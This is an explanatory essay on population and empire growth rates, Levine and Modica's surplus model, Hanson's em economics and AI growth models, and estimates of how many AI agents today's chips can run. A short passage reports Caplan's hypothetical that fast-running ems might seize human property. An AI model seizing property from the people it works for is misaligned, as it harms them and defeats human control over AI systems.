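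Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* cites an estimate that 18% of clans among the Mae Enga, a highland people, went extinct in each 25-year generation. Across the New Guinea groups studied, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Extinction usually meant that a clan lost a war and its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans. Richerson and colleagues explain that so many of the losers survive and join the winners that any genetic difference between the groups soon disappears. Customs can stay different for much longer, because refugees tend to conform to their new neighbours and risk punishment if they don't.

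A simple calculation shows how fast a custom could spread in this way. Suppose that 1% of clans have a custom that protects them completely from extinction, while the rest die out at the median rate. Surviving clans of both kinds split to fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. Each generation, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then rises by a factor of $1/(1-0.167)$, or 1.2. To reach half of all clans, the custom needs

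$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.2} \approx 25 \text{ generations}$$

or about 630 years. At the highest extinction rate in the data it would take about 300 years, and at the lowest about 7,000. Soltis and colleagues themselves concluded that a useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. A real custom would only improve a clan's odds and not make it invincible, so the true time is probably longer.

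This is an estimate of how fast replacement could happen, since nobody observed a custom spreading. Richerson and colleagues admit that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs might have been displacing others. Turchin adds that neighbouring Enga clans share a language and most of their customs, so little changes when one destroys another. Larger groups replace one another far more slowly, which is why the island still has more than a thousand languages. He attributes the slow pace to mountains and forest, which keep wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic speakers each spread across thousands of kilometres.

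People can also copy a successful neighbour without losing a war, which could be much faster than replacement. But copying is usually partial. Carlos Santana and colleagues, in a 2016 commentary on cultural group selection, point out that less successful groups adopt only some of a successful group's traits, citing mixed religions as an example. *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* (2016) presents a more basic objection. Its fieldwork in two regions where many ethnic groups live side by side did not support either the prediction that whole cultural groups are the units that evolve or the prediction that selection makes people culturally more alike.

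The Nuer expanded much faster than the New Guinea calculation allows. A lineage that started with 1% of a region and grew 2% a year faster than its neighbours would have half of it after 230 years, but few peoples have kept up that pace for so long.

### How long empires took to grow

Taagepera measured the growth of empires by their area on maps in historical atlases. *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978) explains that he used area because scholars know much more about the areas of old empires than about their populations. An empire's rise time is the number of years it takes to grow from 20% to 80% of its maximum stable size, a fourfold increase. His figures for Rome, Han China and Russia can be compared with Kelly's for the Nuer, and his year-by-year areas imply rise times of about 40 years for the Mongols and 65 for the Islamic Caliphate.

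| Expanding power | Years to quadruple in area | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Mongol empire | about 40 | 3.4% |
| Islamic Caliphate | about 65 | 2.1% |
| Nuer | 70 | 2.0% |
| Rome | 140 | 1.0% |
| Han China | 160 | 0.9% |
| Russia | 235 | 0.6% |

These rates are surprisingly low. At their 1950 growth rate, the Hutterites would quadruple in 33 years, faster than any empire in the table, and Franklin's colonists would have taken 50 years. Conquest seems fast only compared with the birth rates most peoples had. At the world's average growth rate before 1 CE, a population would take more than 3,400 years to quadruple. A state that doubled its territory every 70 years, as Rome did, was growing about 25 times as fast.

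Rise times also leave out the early stage, when growth is fastest in percentage terms. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Empires*, find that many empires first grew along an S-curve, as bacteria do when they have plenty of food but limited space. Growth on such a curve starts at about twice the average rate in the table. The Inca empire grew from 50,000 square kilometres in 1438 to 1.9 million in 1493, a 38-fold increase at 6.6% a year.

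Taagepera thinks the limit on an empire's size depended largely on how well a ruler could govern from a distance. Before about 650 BC, no empire exceeded 1.1 million square kilometres. Then Persia, helped by relays of messengers, learned to give provincial governors real power without letting them become independent, and by 500 BC it ruled 5.5 million. After that, the largest empire never fell below 2.3 million. On this account, better administration raised the limit, and absorbing conquered people let empires reach it within a few generations.

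Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) warns against trusting every entry in this data. For instance, the empire of the Medes in Iran may never have existed as the lists describe it. Taagepera put it at 3 million square kilometres in 600 BC. Leaving it out would delay the sudden jump in empire size, but the jump would still appear by 500 BC because of the Persian empire.

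Area is also a poor guide to population. Around 800, the Caliphate covered far more land than Tang China but had about 34 million inhabitants to China's 50 million. Taagepera dates a conquest from the start of unbroken tribute, even if the conquered people took centuries to assimilate or never did. His rise times therefore measure how quickly a state gained control over land. A lineage that also has to change people's way of life would need longer.

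Fast growth often didn't last. Taagepera found that large states typically stayed above half their peak size for 130 years, and that those that grew slowly tended to last a little longer, though the link was weak. The Mongols kept more than half their maximum territory for less than a century. *More People, Fewer States*, Taagepera and Nemčok's update of this work, puts the typical duration at about 180 years for the very largest empires and 100 when it includes smaller ones. Neither figure has increased in five thousand years.

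### Counting surplus instead of people

Absorbing more people doesn't necessarily make a state stronger, because people at Malthusian subsistence have nothing left over to support an army. *Anti-Malthus* (Levine and Modica, 2013) models societies that compete through conflict and finds that neither the most crowded society nor the one with the richest inhabitants wins.

The model divides the world into identical plots of land. The people on each plot settle into an arrangement of work, family size and government in which nobody would be better off breaking the rules on their own, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Plots can join into societies, only some of which try to expand. A society's strength is the total "state power" its plots produce.

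A society sometimes loses a plot of land to an invader or to disorder. This is very unlikely when the society is much stronger than its rivals, and quite likely when an expansionist rival is at least as strong. The people on the lost plot then go through upheaval until they settle into a new arrangement. If they don't join the strong expansionist neighbour, it will probably disrupt them again, and this repeats until they join.

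Levine and Modica prove that if there are enough plots of land and serious disruptions are rare, the world spends almost all its time under the strongest expansionist society. They rate each society's strength by the weakest arrangement it tolerates among its members. A restrained society can be much stronger than the strongest expansionist one and still disappear, because its neighbours gradually take its land and it makes no effort to recover it. So expansionism matters less for the first conquest than for winning back what a society loses later.

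To apply the model to population, they let $z$ be the number of people on a plot, $Y(z)$ their total output, and $B$ the output that one person needs for subsistence. What remains are the free resources:

$$Y(z) - Bz$$

Suppose that a plot with $z$ people produces $20\sqrt{z}$ units and each person needs 1 unit. Population can then grow to 400, at which point everyone produces exactly enough to live on and free resources are zero. With one person on the plot, output per head is 20, but free resources are only 19. Free resources peak at 100 units when the plot has 100 people, who produce 200 units and need half of them. If that plot borders one with 400 hungry farmers, the smaller population has the stronger army, because every hour the farmers spend fighting leaves them with less to eat.

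This result depends on customs that keep the population at 100. Levine and Modica give real examples, such as delaying marriage until couples had accumulated property and severely punishing unmarried mothers. Malthus knew about such customs but thought population pressure would overcome them in the long run. In Levine and Modica's model, conflict preserves these customs, because a society that lets its population grow to the limit becomes too weak to defend itself.

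Technology can also have a different effect than in Malthus. If output in the example doubles to $40\sqrt{z}$, the strongest population rises from 100 to 400 and output per head remains 2. As in Malthus, people are no richer, but they stay at twice subsistence. If the land eventually becomes so crowded that extra workers add nothing, better technology makes people richer instead. For farming, however, Levine and Modica cite research by Bowles and Choi suggesting that early farmers were worse off than foragers but had enough people, and enough total surplus, to overwhelm them.

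Even a large surplus helps a society in conflict only if it is spent on fighting. Levine and Modica compare a society that turns its surplus into jewellery with one that turns it into swords. People would rather have jewellery, but the society with swords survives. A king who spends his revenue on palaces is as vulnerable as the society with jewellery, however many taxpayers he has. Restrained and expansionist lineages differ in the same way, but here the surplus must be large as well as committed to growth.

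Population alone is therefore not enough to measure expansion. One also needs to know how much each person produces above subsistence, who controls that surplus and what they spend it on. Rome's alliances added to its military strength because the allies' main obligation was to send soldiers. An emperor who gained ten million subjects but needed everything they produced to feed and police them would be no stronger than before. It also matters whose income historians measure. French peasants might live close to subsistence, but Levine and Modica point out that their king could pay for almost continual wars, so somebody was collecting a surplus.

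The Mongols are hard for this theory to explain, because they conquered China even though China produced a far larger surplus. Levine and Modica can partly account for this, since they expect aggressive peoples without lasting institutions to do much of the conquering, and they cite Alexander and Timur as examples. But the Mongol conquest also suggests that a single number for strength leaves out too much. A steppe herder was already a trained cavalryman, and his family could look after the animals while he fought, so Mongolia had an unusually large supply of soldiers despite its small surplus of goods.

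Their assumption that two strong expansionist societies cannot coexist for long is also hard to reconcile with modern history. Taagepera's data show the Spanish and Russian empires at nearly the same size for two centuries. Oceans and distance kept them apart, but the model includes neither. The model also has no timescale for the strongest society's victory, which could take centuries, as in New Guinea, or a single lifetime, as it did for the Inca.

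## What happens to an economy when workers can be copied?

Even states that gained subjects by conquest depended on someone having raised them. A copied worker doesn't have to be raised and needs only hardware to run on, so the number of workers depends on what their work earns compared with what the hardware costs. Much of the economics of this starts from Robin Hanson's writing on emulations, or ems, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains.

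### The lawyer's copy

In a 1994 essay, which still calls ems "uploads", Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is an em. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start without them.

Hanson supposes that a contract lawyer will agree to be copied if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which means earning enough to cover some minimum standard of living. If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can start with no money, because it can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist.

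Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and one of them will agree to be copied if the copy keeps at least $20,000 a year after repaying the loan that funded it. Repayments are $15,000 a year, so the first copy would have $65,000 more than that minimum, and she agrees. She agrees to further copies for the same reason, but each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little. She stops only when the wage reaches $35,000. By then, lawyers who wanted at least $60,000 have left the trade, and a large share of those who remain are copies of her.

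Hanson argues that wages would fall even if most ems refused to be copied, as long as there were too many willing ems for them to band together and keep wages up. The argument also applies to trades in which no em is trained. If the wage in a trade covers an em's minimum plus the cost of learning the work, someone will lend the money to train copies.

Wages stop falling when either almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at that wage, or ems are so poor that a further cut would damage their work and cost them more than it saved. Hanson expected selection among ems to weaken the first limit, because the ems who accept the lowest wages make the most copies.

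This is the Malthusian model with a much shorter delay. English wages took about two centuries to fall back after the plagues, but ems' wages would fall back in the time it takes to arrange loans and build computers.

Total wealth rises, but more of it goes to owners and less to workers. Hanson thought that ordinary people who held shares, land and loans to ems could stop working and keep getting richer. He thought people whose only asset was their ability to work would be in trouble, so he advised his readers to diversify.

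### The growth model

In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the argument into equations. They cover ems and any other software that can do a person's job. Total output is

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

Here $A$ is the general level of technology, $L$ is labour, $M$ is ordinary computers, and $K$ is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. Labour is the sum of human workers $H$ and machine workers $U$. An ordinary computer helps an accountant, while a machine worker does the accountant's job.

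Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, 1% more labour adds about 0.25% to output. Hanson chose exponents that add up to less than 1, so doubling all of these inputs less than doubles output. One can think of the gap between their sum and 1 as the share of land and other things that nobody can make more of.

An investor who buys a computer at price $P$ gives up the interest that money could have earned elsewhere at a yearly rate $I$. The computer's price also falls at a yearly rate $d$. To be worth buying, the computer must therefore earn $(I + d)P$ a year.

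In the model, a machine worker costs the same as an ordinary computer. If machine workers earned more, investors would buy only machine workers until the extra labour had pushed their earnings down. If they earned less, investors would buy ordinary computers instead. Both therefore end up earning the same amount. Employers can swap a person for a machine worker, so the person earns that amount too:

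$$w = (I + d)P$$

When growth is steady, $I$ and $d$ stay constant, and wages fall at the same rate as computer prices. Suppose a computer that can do one person's work costs $100,000, interest is 10%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes $d$ about 0.35. The wage starts at about $45,000 and falls to about $22,000 after two years and about $1,400 after ten.

This wage is subsistence for a machine worker because it just covers the cost of the hardware (Hanson's equations leave out power). Under the formula, wages can fall below what a person needs for food and rent.

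None of this happens while computers are too expensive to replace any workers. During that time, $U$ is zero and wages rise with output per person, as they have in modern times.

The growth rate follows from the same reasoning. Let $g$ be the growth rate of output, $a$ that of technology and $n$ that of the human population. Investors add ordinary capital in step with output, so it grows at $g$. They also keep spending on computers in step with output, but each year the money buys more of them, so the number of computers grows at $g + d$. Adding up the contributions to growth without machine workers gives

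$$g = a + \alpha n + \beta g + \gamma (g + d) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{a + \alpha n + \gamma d}{1 - \beta - \gamma}$$

Once machines do nearly all the work, labour also grows at $g + d$ instead of $n$, and the result is

$$g = \frac{a + (\alpha + \gamma)\, d}{1 - \alpha - \beta - \gamma}$$

Hanson set $\alpha$ at 0.25, $\beta$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.02. He assumed that the population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Without machine workers, growth is 0.0207 / 0.48, or 4.3% a year, and the economy doubles every 16 years. With machine workers, growth is 0.1036 / 0.23, or 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

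The number of machine workers grows even faster, at $g + d$, or about 80% a year. This is about nineteen times the growth rate of the Hutterites in 1950, and it doubles the number of workers roughly every ten months. Because the number of workers grows faster than output, each one produces less value every year.

In these equations, copying workers would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3% if computer prices stopped falling. The acceleration comes from combining machine workers with falling computer prices, because computers, the input that gets cheaper fastest, can then replace human labor, the input that grows slowest.

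Hanson also considered jobs that only humans can do, perhaps because customers attach status to being served by a real person. If these jobs still account for 5% of output, growth falls to 31% and the doubling time rises to 27 months.

| Case | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers, constant computer prices | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers, 5% of output from human-only jobs | 31% | 27 months |
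| Machine workers in every job | 45% | 18 months |

The 5% matters far more for wages than for growth. People now receive a constant share of a rapidly growing total, so their wages rise by almost 30% a year instead of falling. Their share would first drop from 25% to 5%, though, so at that pace wages would take about five years to return to their starting level.

In a second version of the model, machines take over jobs one type at a time, beginning with those where people have the smallest advantage. Every job a machine takes makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. The takeover can still be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th. If output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years.

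### What the result depends on

The sum $L = H + U$ makes machine workers perfect substitutes for people, so an employer with enough machines needs no people for any task. This assumption causes the fall in wages, and economists have criticised it more than any other part of the model.

Hanson also assumed that new capital appears as soon as someone pays for it. This removes any limit on how fast the economy can grow, whereas real chip factories take years to build. He ignored wear and tear as well, but this matters less. If computers wore out, wages would be higher, because a machine worker would have to earn more to be worth buying, but the long-run growth rate would stay the same.

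Less obviously, growth of 45% a year requires the owners of capital to reinvest nearly everything. Hanson's equations don't fix the saving rate directly, but one can work it out. With logarithmic preferences, which he gives as an example, and a discount rate of 2% a year, investors must put about three-quarters of output back into capital. About a quarter of all output would go on computers and machine workers. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) puts US spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2% of GDP.

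Other changes would make growth faster. Hanson assumed that technology improves at the same pace however fast the economy grows. When he instead let it improve with production experience, cutting the human share of output from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth kept accelerating and never settled at a steady rate. The model is too sensitive for its 45% figure to be a forecast, but it can show which way copying pushes an economy.

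### A doubling every month

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of ems. In a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, wages would again fall to "near the full cost of the computer hardware", and talent would stop commanding a premium. Anybody could copy the best lawyer as cheaply as the worst, so brilliant lawyers would become as plentiful as any other kind of worker. Pay would still vary with the cost of training, but employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

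The largest change in the book was to the growth rate. Hanson chose a doubling time of one month, which would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. Scarce inputs had limited growth in his 2001 work, but in the book raw materials stay plentiful for some time, and growth depends mainly on how fast factories can build more factories and more ems.

Hanson gave two arguments for this speed, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a second review on Econlib. The first is that some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in five weeks. The second is that farming societies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time between a week and a month.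 Hanson called this a weak clue.

Caplan thought both arguments very poor. He wrote that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, and that if ems were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's growth rate.

He seems right about the month. A printer in a workshop gets its power and materials from the rest of the economy, and those would have to double too. But his own guess looks too low. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that China, with ordinary workers, sustained growth of around 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries.

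Caplan also objected to Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized". In the book, most humans live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities. Caplan wrote that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90% of the industrial world's wealth, no matter how few of the jobs they did. When a reader also expected humans to stay in control, Hanson asked how much control shareholders really have over public companies.

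Caplan himself then gave a reason to worry about the human stake. Ems can run much faster than people, so many generations of them could pass in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the chance over one human year would be about 40%. He didn't expect a seizure, because he thought employers would copy only the most docile people.

That last point also weakens Hanson's method, because much of the book predicts what ems would do from what people do in similar situations. If employers copied only humble workaholics with no private life, ordinary people would be a poor guide, and ems would have more in common with other kinds of AI than Hanson allows. That would undermine much of the book's detail about em society, but not the wage argument, which depends only on workers being available for the price of their hardware, and docile ems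 would make wages fall faster.

### Tasks that machines can't do

In Hanson's equations, plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume instead that an economy consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Output then depends mostly on the least productive tasks. They connect this to Baumol's cost disease. For example, farming became much more productive, so food became cheap and farming shrank as a share of the economy. Most spending now goes to things that are still hard to produce.

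In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until almost none are left. Growth still settles at about 2% a year, and workers earn around two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and everything else has become cheap.

Erdil and Besiroglu give an example in which output rises 100-fold even though machines can't do a tenth of the work. Each task causes a delay that halves when twice as many workers do the task, and output depends on the total delay. Machines make 90% of tasks practically instantaneous, which cuts the total delay to a tenth. Workers from those tasks then move to the remaining ones, so each has ten times as many people, and the delay falls to a hundredth of its original length. If the economy needed every task in fixed proportions, output would still rise tenfold.

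Leaving a tenth of tasks unautomated limits how large the economy can get, but still allows a very large jump. The growth rate depends on how long the jump takes. A 100-fold increase is growth of 26% a year if it takes 20 years, but only 6% a year if it takes 80. The calculation also assumes that machines can do unlimited work on the tasks they take over, and that displaced workers can do whatever is left. If the remaining tasks are surgery and plumbing, displaced translators would need years of training to do them.

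Bottlenecks can also be physical. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, whose speed has risen about 100-billion-fold since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved modestly and is limited by thermodynamics. Cheaper computing hasn't made the economy grow faster so far. The limits on power plants matter for copying because every copy needs electricity.

Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that buildings and roads cover only about 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. This is a good answer about the capacity limit, but it doesn't settle how fast anybody can build the power plants.

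If machines could do every task, including research, Aghion and colleagues' equations also give accelerating growth. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether machines will take over the last few tasks soon, later or never.

### Would wages really fall?

Trammell and Korinek find that in almost every model where machines can do people's jobs, growth speeds up and the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would get a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total.

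They compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as everybody else, wages return to their old level once there are enough buildings and tools for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, both groups gain by specialising, and total wages for the existing population rise, although workers in some trades lose. On this view, the fall in wages that Hanson describes happens only if something else is scarce.

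Land could be the scarce resource, as it was for Malthus. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and the amount of land is fixed, adding robots lowers human wages. If they are imperfect substitutes, the result depends on how easily employers can swap one for the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 20 means that when human labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, employers raise the ratio of machines to human labour by about 20%.

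When land receives 5% of income and only the machines improve, wages fall in Trammell and Korinek's formula if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 20, which is close to perfect substitution. If land received 23%, the share implied by Hanson's exponents, an elasticity of about 4 would be enough. Hanson's wage result therefore requires either machine workers that are almost interchangeable with people or an economy in which land and other fixed resources receive a much larger share of income than they do now. Trammell and Korinek put the natural-resource share below 5%.

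Land also affects growth. In their version with perfect substitutes, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by land's share. If technology improves by 1% a year, a land share of 5% gives 20% annual growth, and a share of 23% gives 4.3%, the same rate as in Hanson's model with constant computer prices.

Wages can also fall when land isn't scarce, if investors stop buying tools for people. An investor who would have bought tractors for farm workers may instead buy robots that farm on their own. The workers then have fewer tools and produce less, unless their remaining tools improve quickly enough to compensate.

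High wages don't protect people for long either. Trammell and Korinek, building on Hanson, show that a robot that is too expensive today becomes profitable once ordinary growth has raised wages enough. People might keep some work because customers prefer a human, as in childcare, sport or religious services. Hanson's 5% case suggests even a small protected share could make workers rich, but nobody knows how large the share would be.

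### Newer estimates

Erdil and Besiroglu built a simple model in which an economy can invest in AI workers as well as ordinary capital. They held technology and hardware prices constant. Output still grows by more than 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, if the economy saves a fifth of its income and an AI that does one person's work costs at most about $15,000 in hardware and electricity. They based this figure on 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs.

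Hanson's model gave only 4.3% growth when computer prices were constant. Erdil and Besiroglu get faster growth mainly because their model leaves out land and other fixed inputs, so doubling the workers and the machines doubles output. Their result is also sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. If each one cost $150,000, the economy would have to save all of its income to reach 30% growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an objection that applies to any economy of copies. When the human population doubles, output can double because the new people consume as much as everybody else. GDP would not normally count what AI agents consume, so the extra workers would have to make existing people much richer, or build more capital, to raise measured GDP much. They reply that giving everybody the living standard of the richest would multiply output many times, even without new inventions. They put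 the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Modelling for RAND, a US research organisation, gives much lower numbers. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World", where AI only helps people work, with an "Agent World", where AI agents can replace them completely. The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year. Each agent does the work of one to ten people.

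Sytsma ran the model many times with different assumptions for 2025 to 2045. On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and by 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large. A few extreme runs pull these averages up. The median growth advantage was 2.6 points a year, which over 20 years compounds to an economy only about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster, because the agents were inefficient and had too little hardware.

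Sytsma calls his results an upper bound because he assumes the agents are safe and nobody obstructs their use. Yet growth in Agent World averages only 4–6% a year, while Hanson's model gives 45% with the same perfect substitution. Much of the difference probably comes from investment in computing hardware, which takes between 0.3% and 10% of output in Sytsma's runs and about a quarter in Hanson's. Sytsma also finds that the two most important factors are this investment rate and the number of agents that a given amount of hardware can run.

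Both models tie the number of workers to hardware, but copies can also do research that improves hardware and software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, automated research in one field makes research in other fields more productive. In the second, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

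Trammell and Korinek review estimates of that difficulty. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has to grow about three times as fast as the technology it produces, so automating research would not be enough on its own to sustain accelerating growth. AI software efficiency, however, seems to have grown somewhat faster than the number of researchers. If that continued after automation, each round of research would let the same chips run enough extra AI researchers to make the next round faster.

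In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other fields leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth rises without limit in the equations. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Much of the argument depends on that condition, but there is little evidence about it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from September 2026, still lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as future work, and it proposes surveys and field experiments inside AI companies to measure the key quantities.

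### How trained agents differ from ems

A company that owns an AI model, or pays for access to it, starts another copy of a trained agent when it expects the work to bring in more than the copy costs to run. The agent doesn't weigh whether its copy would have a life worth living. Hanson's growth model allows for this, because its equations are the same whether investors recover their money from independent machines that repay loans or from machines they own outright.

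Ems (emulated human minds) want some leisure and comfort, so their wages fall to subsistence in stages, as ems who accept less replace those who want more. Hanson listed the expenses that remain as computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. A trained AI agent starts at subsistence because it draws no wage and needs only its hardware and power.

The price of an AI agent's work can stay well above the cost of running it if one company controls every copy of the model, because the copies then don't undercut each other. In the essay, the lawyer's copies do compete, until they earn only their minimum. Suppose an agent costs $1 an hour to run and does work for which a person charges $40. A company with the only such model could charge $35. A rival with an equally good model would push the price down towards $1, and human wages for that work would follow. Hanson expected similar limits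 on competition among ems, whose families might agree to restrict their numbers and so recover the cost of their training.

Everything an agent earns above its running cost goes to people or companies. This makes Caplan's case for the human stake stronger than it was for ems, who might save, own property and demand rights. But his case is about humans as a group, and a company's shareholders could collect the income of a million agents while the workers those agents replaced got nothing. In Levine and Modica's terms, those profits are free resources, which the owners can spend on more chips or on something else.

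The assumption of perfect substitution also fits trained agents less well. An em can do any mental work that its original could, and with a good enough robot body, physical work too. Trained agents have uneven abilities, and Trammell and Korinek note that robotics has advanced more slowly than AI for mental work. Bottlenecks should therefore hold back an economy of trained agents more at first. A company might start thousands of extra programmers in minutes but still have to wait for human electricians to wire the building that houses their chips.

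## How many AI agents can today's chips run?

Adding another agent is quick and cheap once a data centre has power and an idle chip. The cost depends mainly on whether the chip's memory already holds the model's weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, has published several estimates of how many agents the world's chips could run. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, which in May 2026 was the most capable model whose weights anybody could download.

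### What one more copy costs

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they fill 500 GB of memory, more than any single chip in the example has, so the operator spreads them over a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. To start the model on a free rack, the operator first copies the weights from storage into the chips' memory, which takes 50 seconds at 10 GB a second. The software also needs some time to start, so the whole process probably takes a few minutes.

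Each additional copy on that rack shares the same weights and needs only its own key-value cache. For an 8,000-token conversation, the cache is 280 MB and computing it takes about a thousandth of a second of the rack's time. An agent that has read 128,000 tokens of code and documents needs 16 times as much, about 4.5 GB. Kimi's cache is small because the model stores it in compressed form. At 50,000 tokens it would take about 1.75 GB, less than half of what Jaiswal and colleagues measured for a model with one-thirtieth as many weights.

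Sharing also saves time. To write a token, the chips have to move all 500 GB of weights from memory to the arithmetic circuits, which takes the rack at least 0.87 milliseconds, but hundreds of users can share each pass. In Epoch AI's calculation, the rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 users share it, each with 8,000 tokens of context. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and each new user slows down the others. With 25,000 tokens of context each, this happens at only 130 users.

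The electricity to run an AI agent costs little. On a benchmark of coding agents, NVIDIA reports that its GB300 chip runs 57.5 agents at once, or 61,400 per megawatt, which is about 16 watts per agent. The older H200 runs 1.4 agents per chip, at about 385 watts per agent. These are a vendor's figures for its own products, and they leave out cooling and networking because the benchmark counts only the power that the AI chips draw, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. But even if an agent on the GB300 used twice as much power, its electricity would cost about a third of a cent an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

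The chip costs more than the electricity. AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a GB300 costs $50,000, lasts five years and runs 57 agents the whole time, each agent's share of the price is about $880, or 2 cents an hour.

Customers pay far more than this for a leading model, which may be much larger and whose price also has to cover the developer's other costs. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) for Epoch AI, gives an example. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, used 100,000 to a million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, the task cost $1 to $10, while an engineer would have earned $50 to $100 for it.

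### Dividing by the brain

One way to turn a stock of chips into a number of workers is to ask how many human brains it could imitate. A common guess is that a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. Denain and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's chips as they stood in autumn 2025. From press reports, they estimated that the company used the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run its models, as opposed to training new ones. Chips rarely work at full speed when they run models, so Denain and colleagues assumed that these reached only 5% to 30% of it, or about $10^{25}$ operations a day. That gives

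$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{15} \times 86{,}400} \approx 116{,}000$$

brains working around the clock. People work about eight hours a day, so this is the equivalent of roughly 350,000 workers.

Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and a model may need far fewer to do the same work. GPT-5 probably used between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token. At that rate, $10^{15}$ operations a second would produce 1,700 to 10,000 tokens a second, whereas a person thinks at about eight tokens a second. Dividing the available computation by the brain's therefore gives each worker hundreds of times more than GPT-5 needs to match the speed of human thought. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of an AI worker's cost has the same weakness, because they also started from the brain's computation.

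### Dividing by a worker's tokens

Denain and colleagues preferred to count tokens, and they estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways. First, OpenAI's chips could perform enough operations to produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, ChatGPT users received about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other customers, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, so the figure is at least plausible.

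Deciding how many tokens make up a day's human work is harder. People think much more than they write, so Denain and colleagues used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This estimate assumes that a GPT-5 token achieves as much as a token of human thought. They checked this using programming tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and records how long people need for the same tasks. If GPT-5 needs 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human work, it needs 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. The same 19 trillion tokens are then enough to do the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people.

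This second conversion seems better because it starts from finished work, but it covers only programming. In translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would use while thinking. Denain and colleagues therefore blended the two conversions and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

They also describe the brain-based count as about 500 times smaller than their own, but their 7 million is only 60 times the brain-based 116,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of around 50 million, and the article's subtitle refers to tens of millions of workers. The factor and the subtitle are probably both left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

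### Counting by memory

Estimates of how many agents a chip can run are too high if they consider only computing power and memory runs out first. Jaiswal and colleagues ran short of memory with only 20 agents. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) calls this limit a "memory capacity wall", which a chip can hit while it still has computing power and bandwidth to spare.

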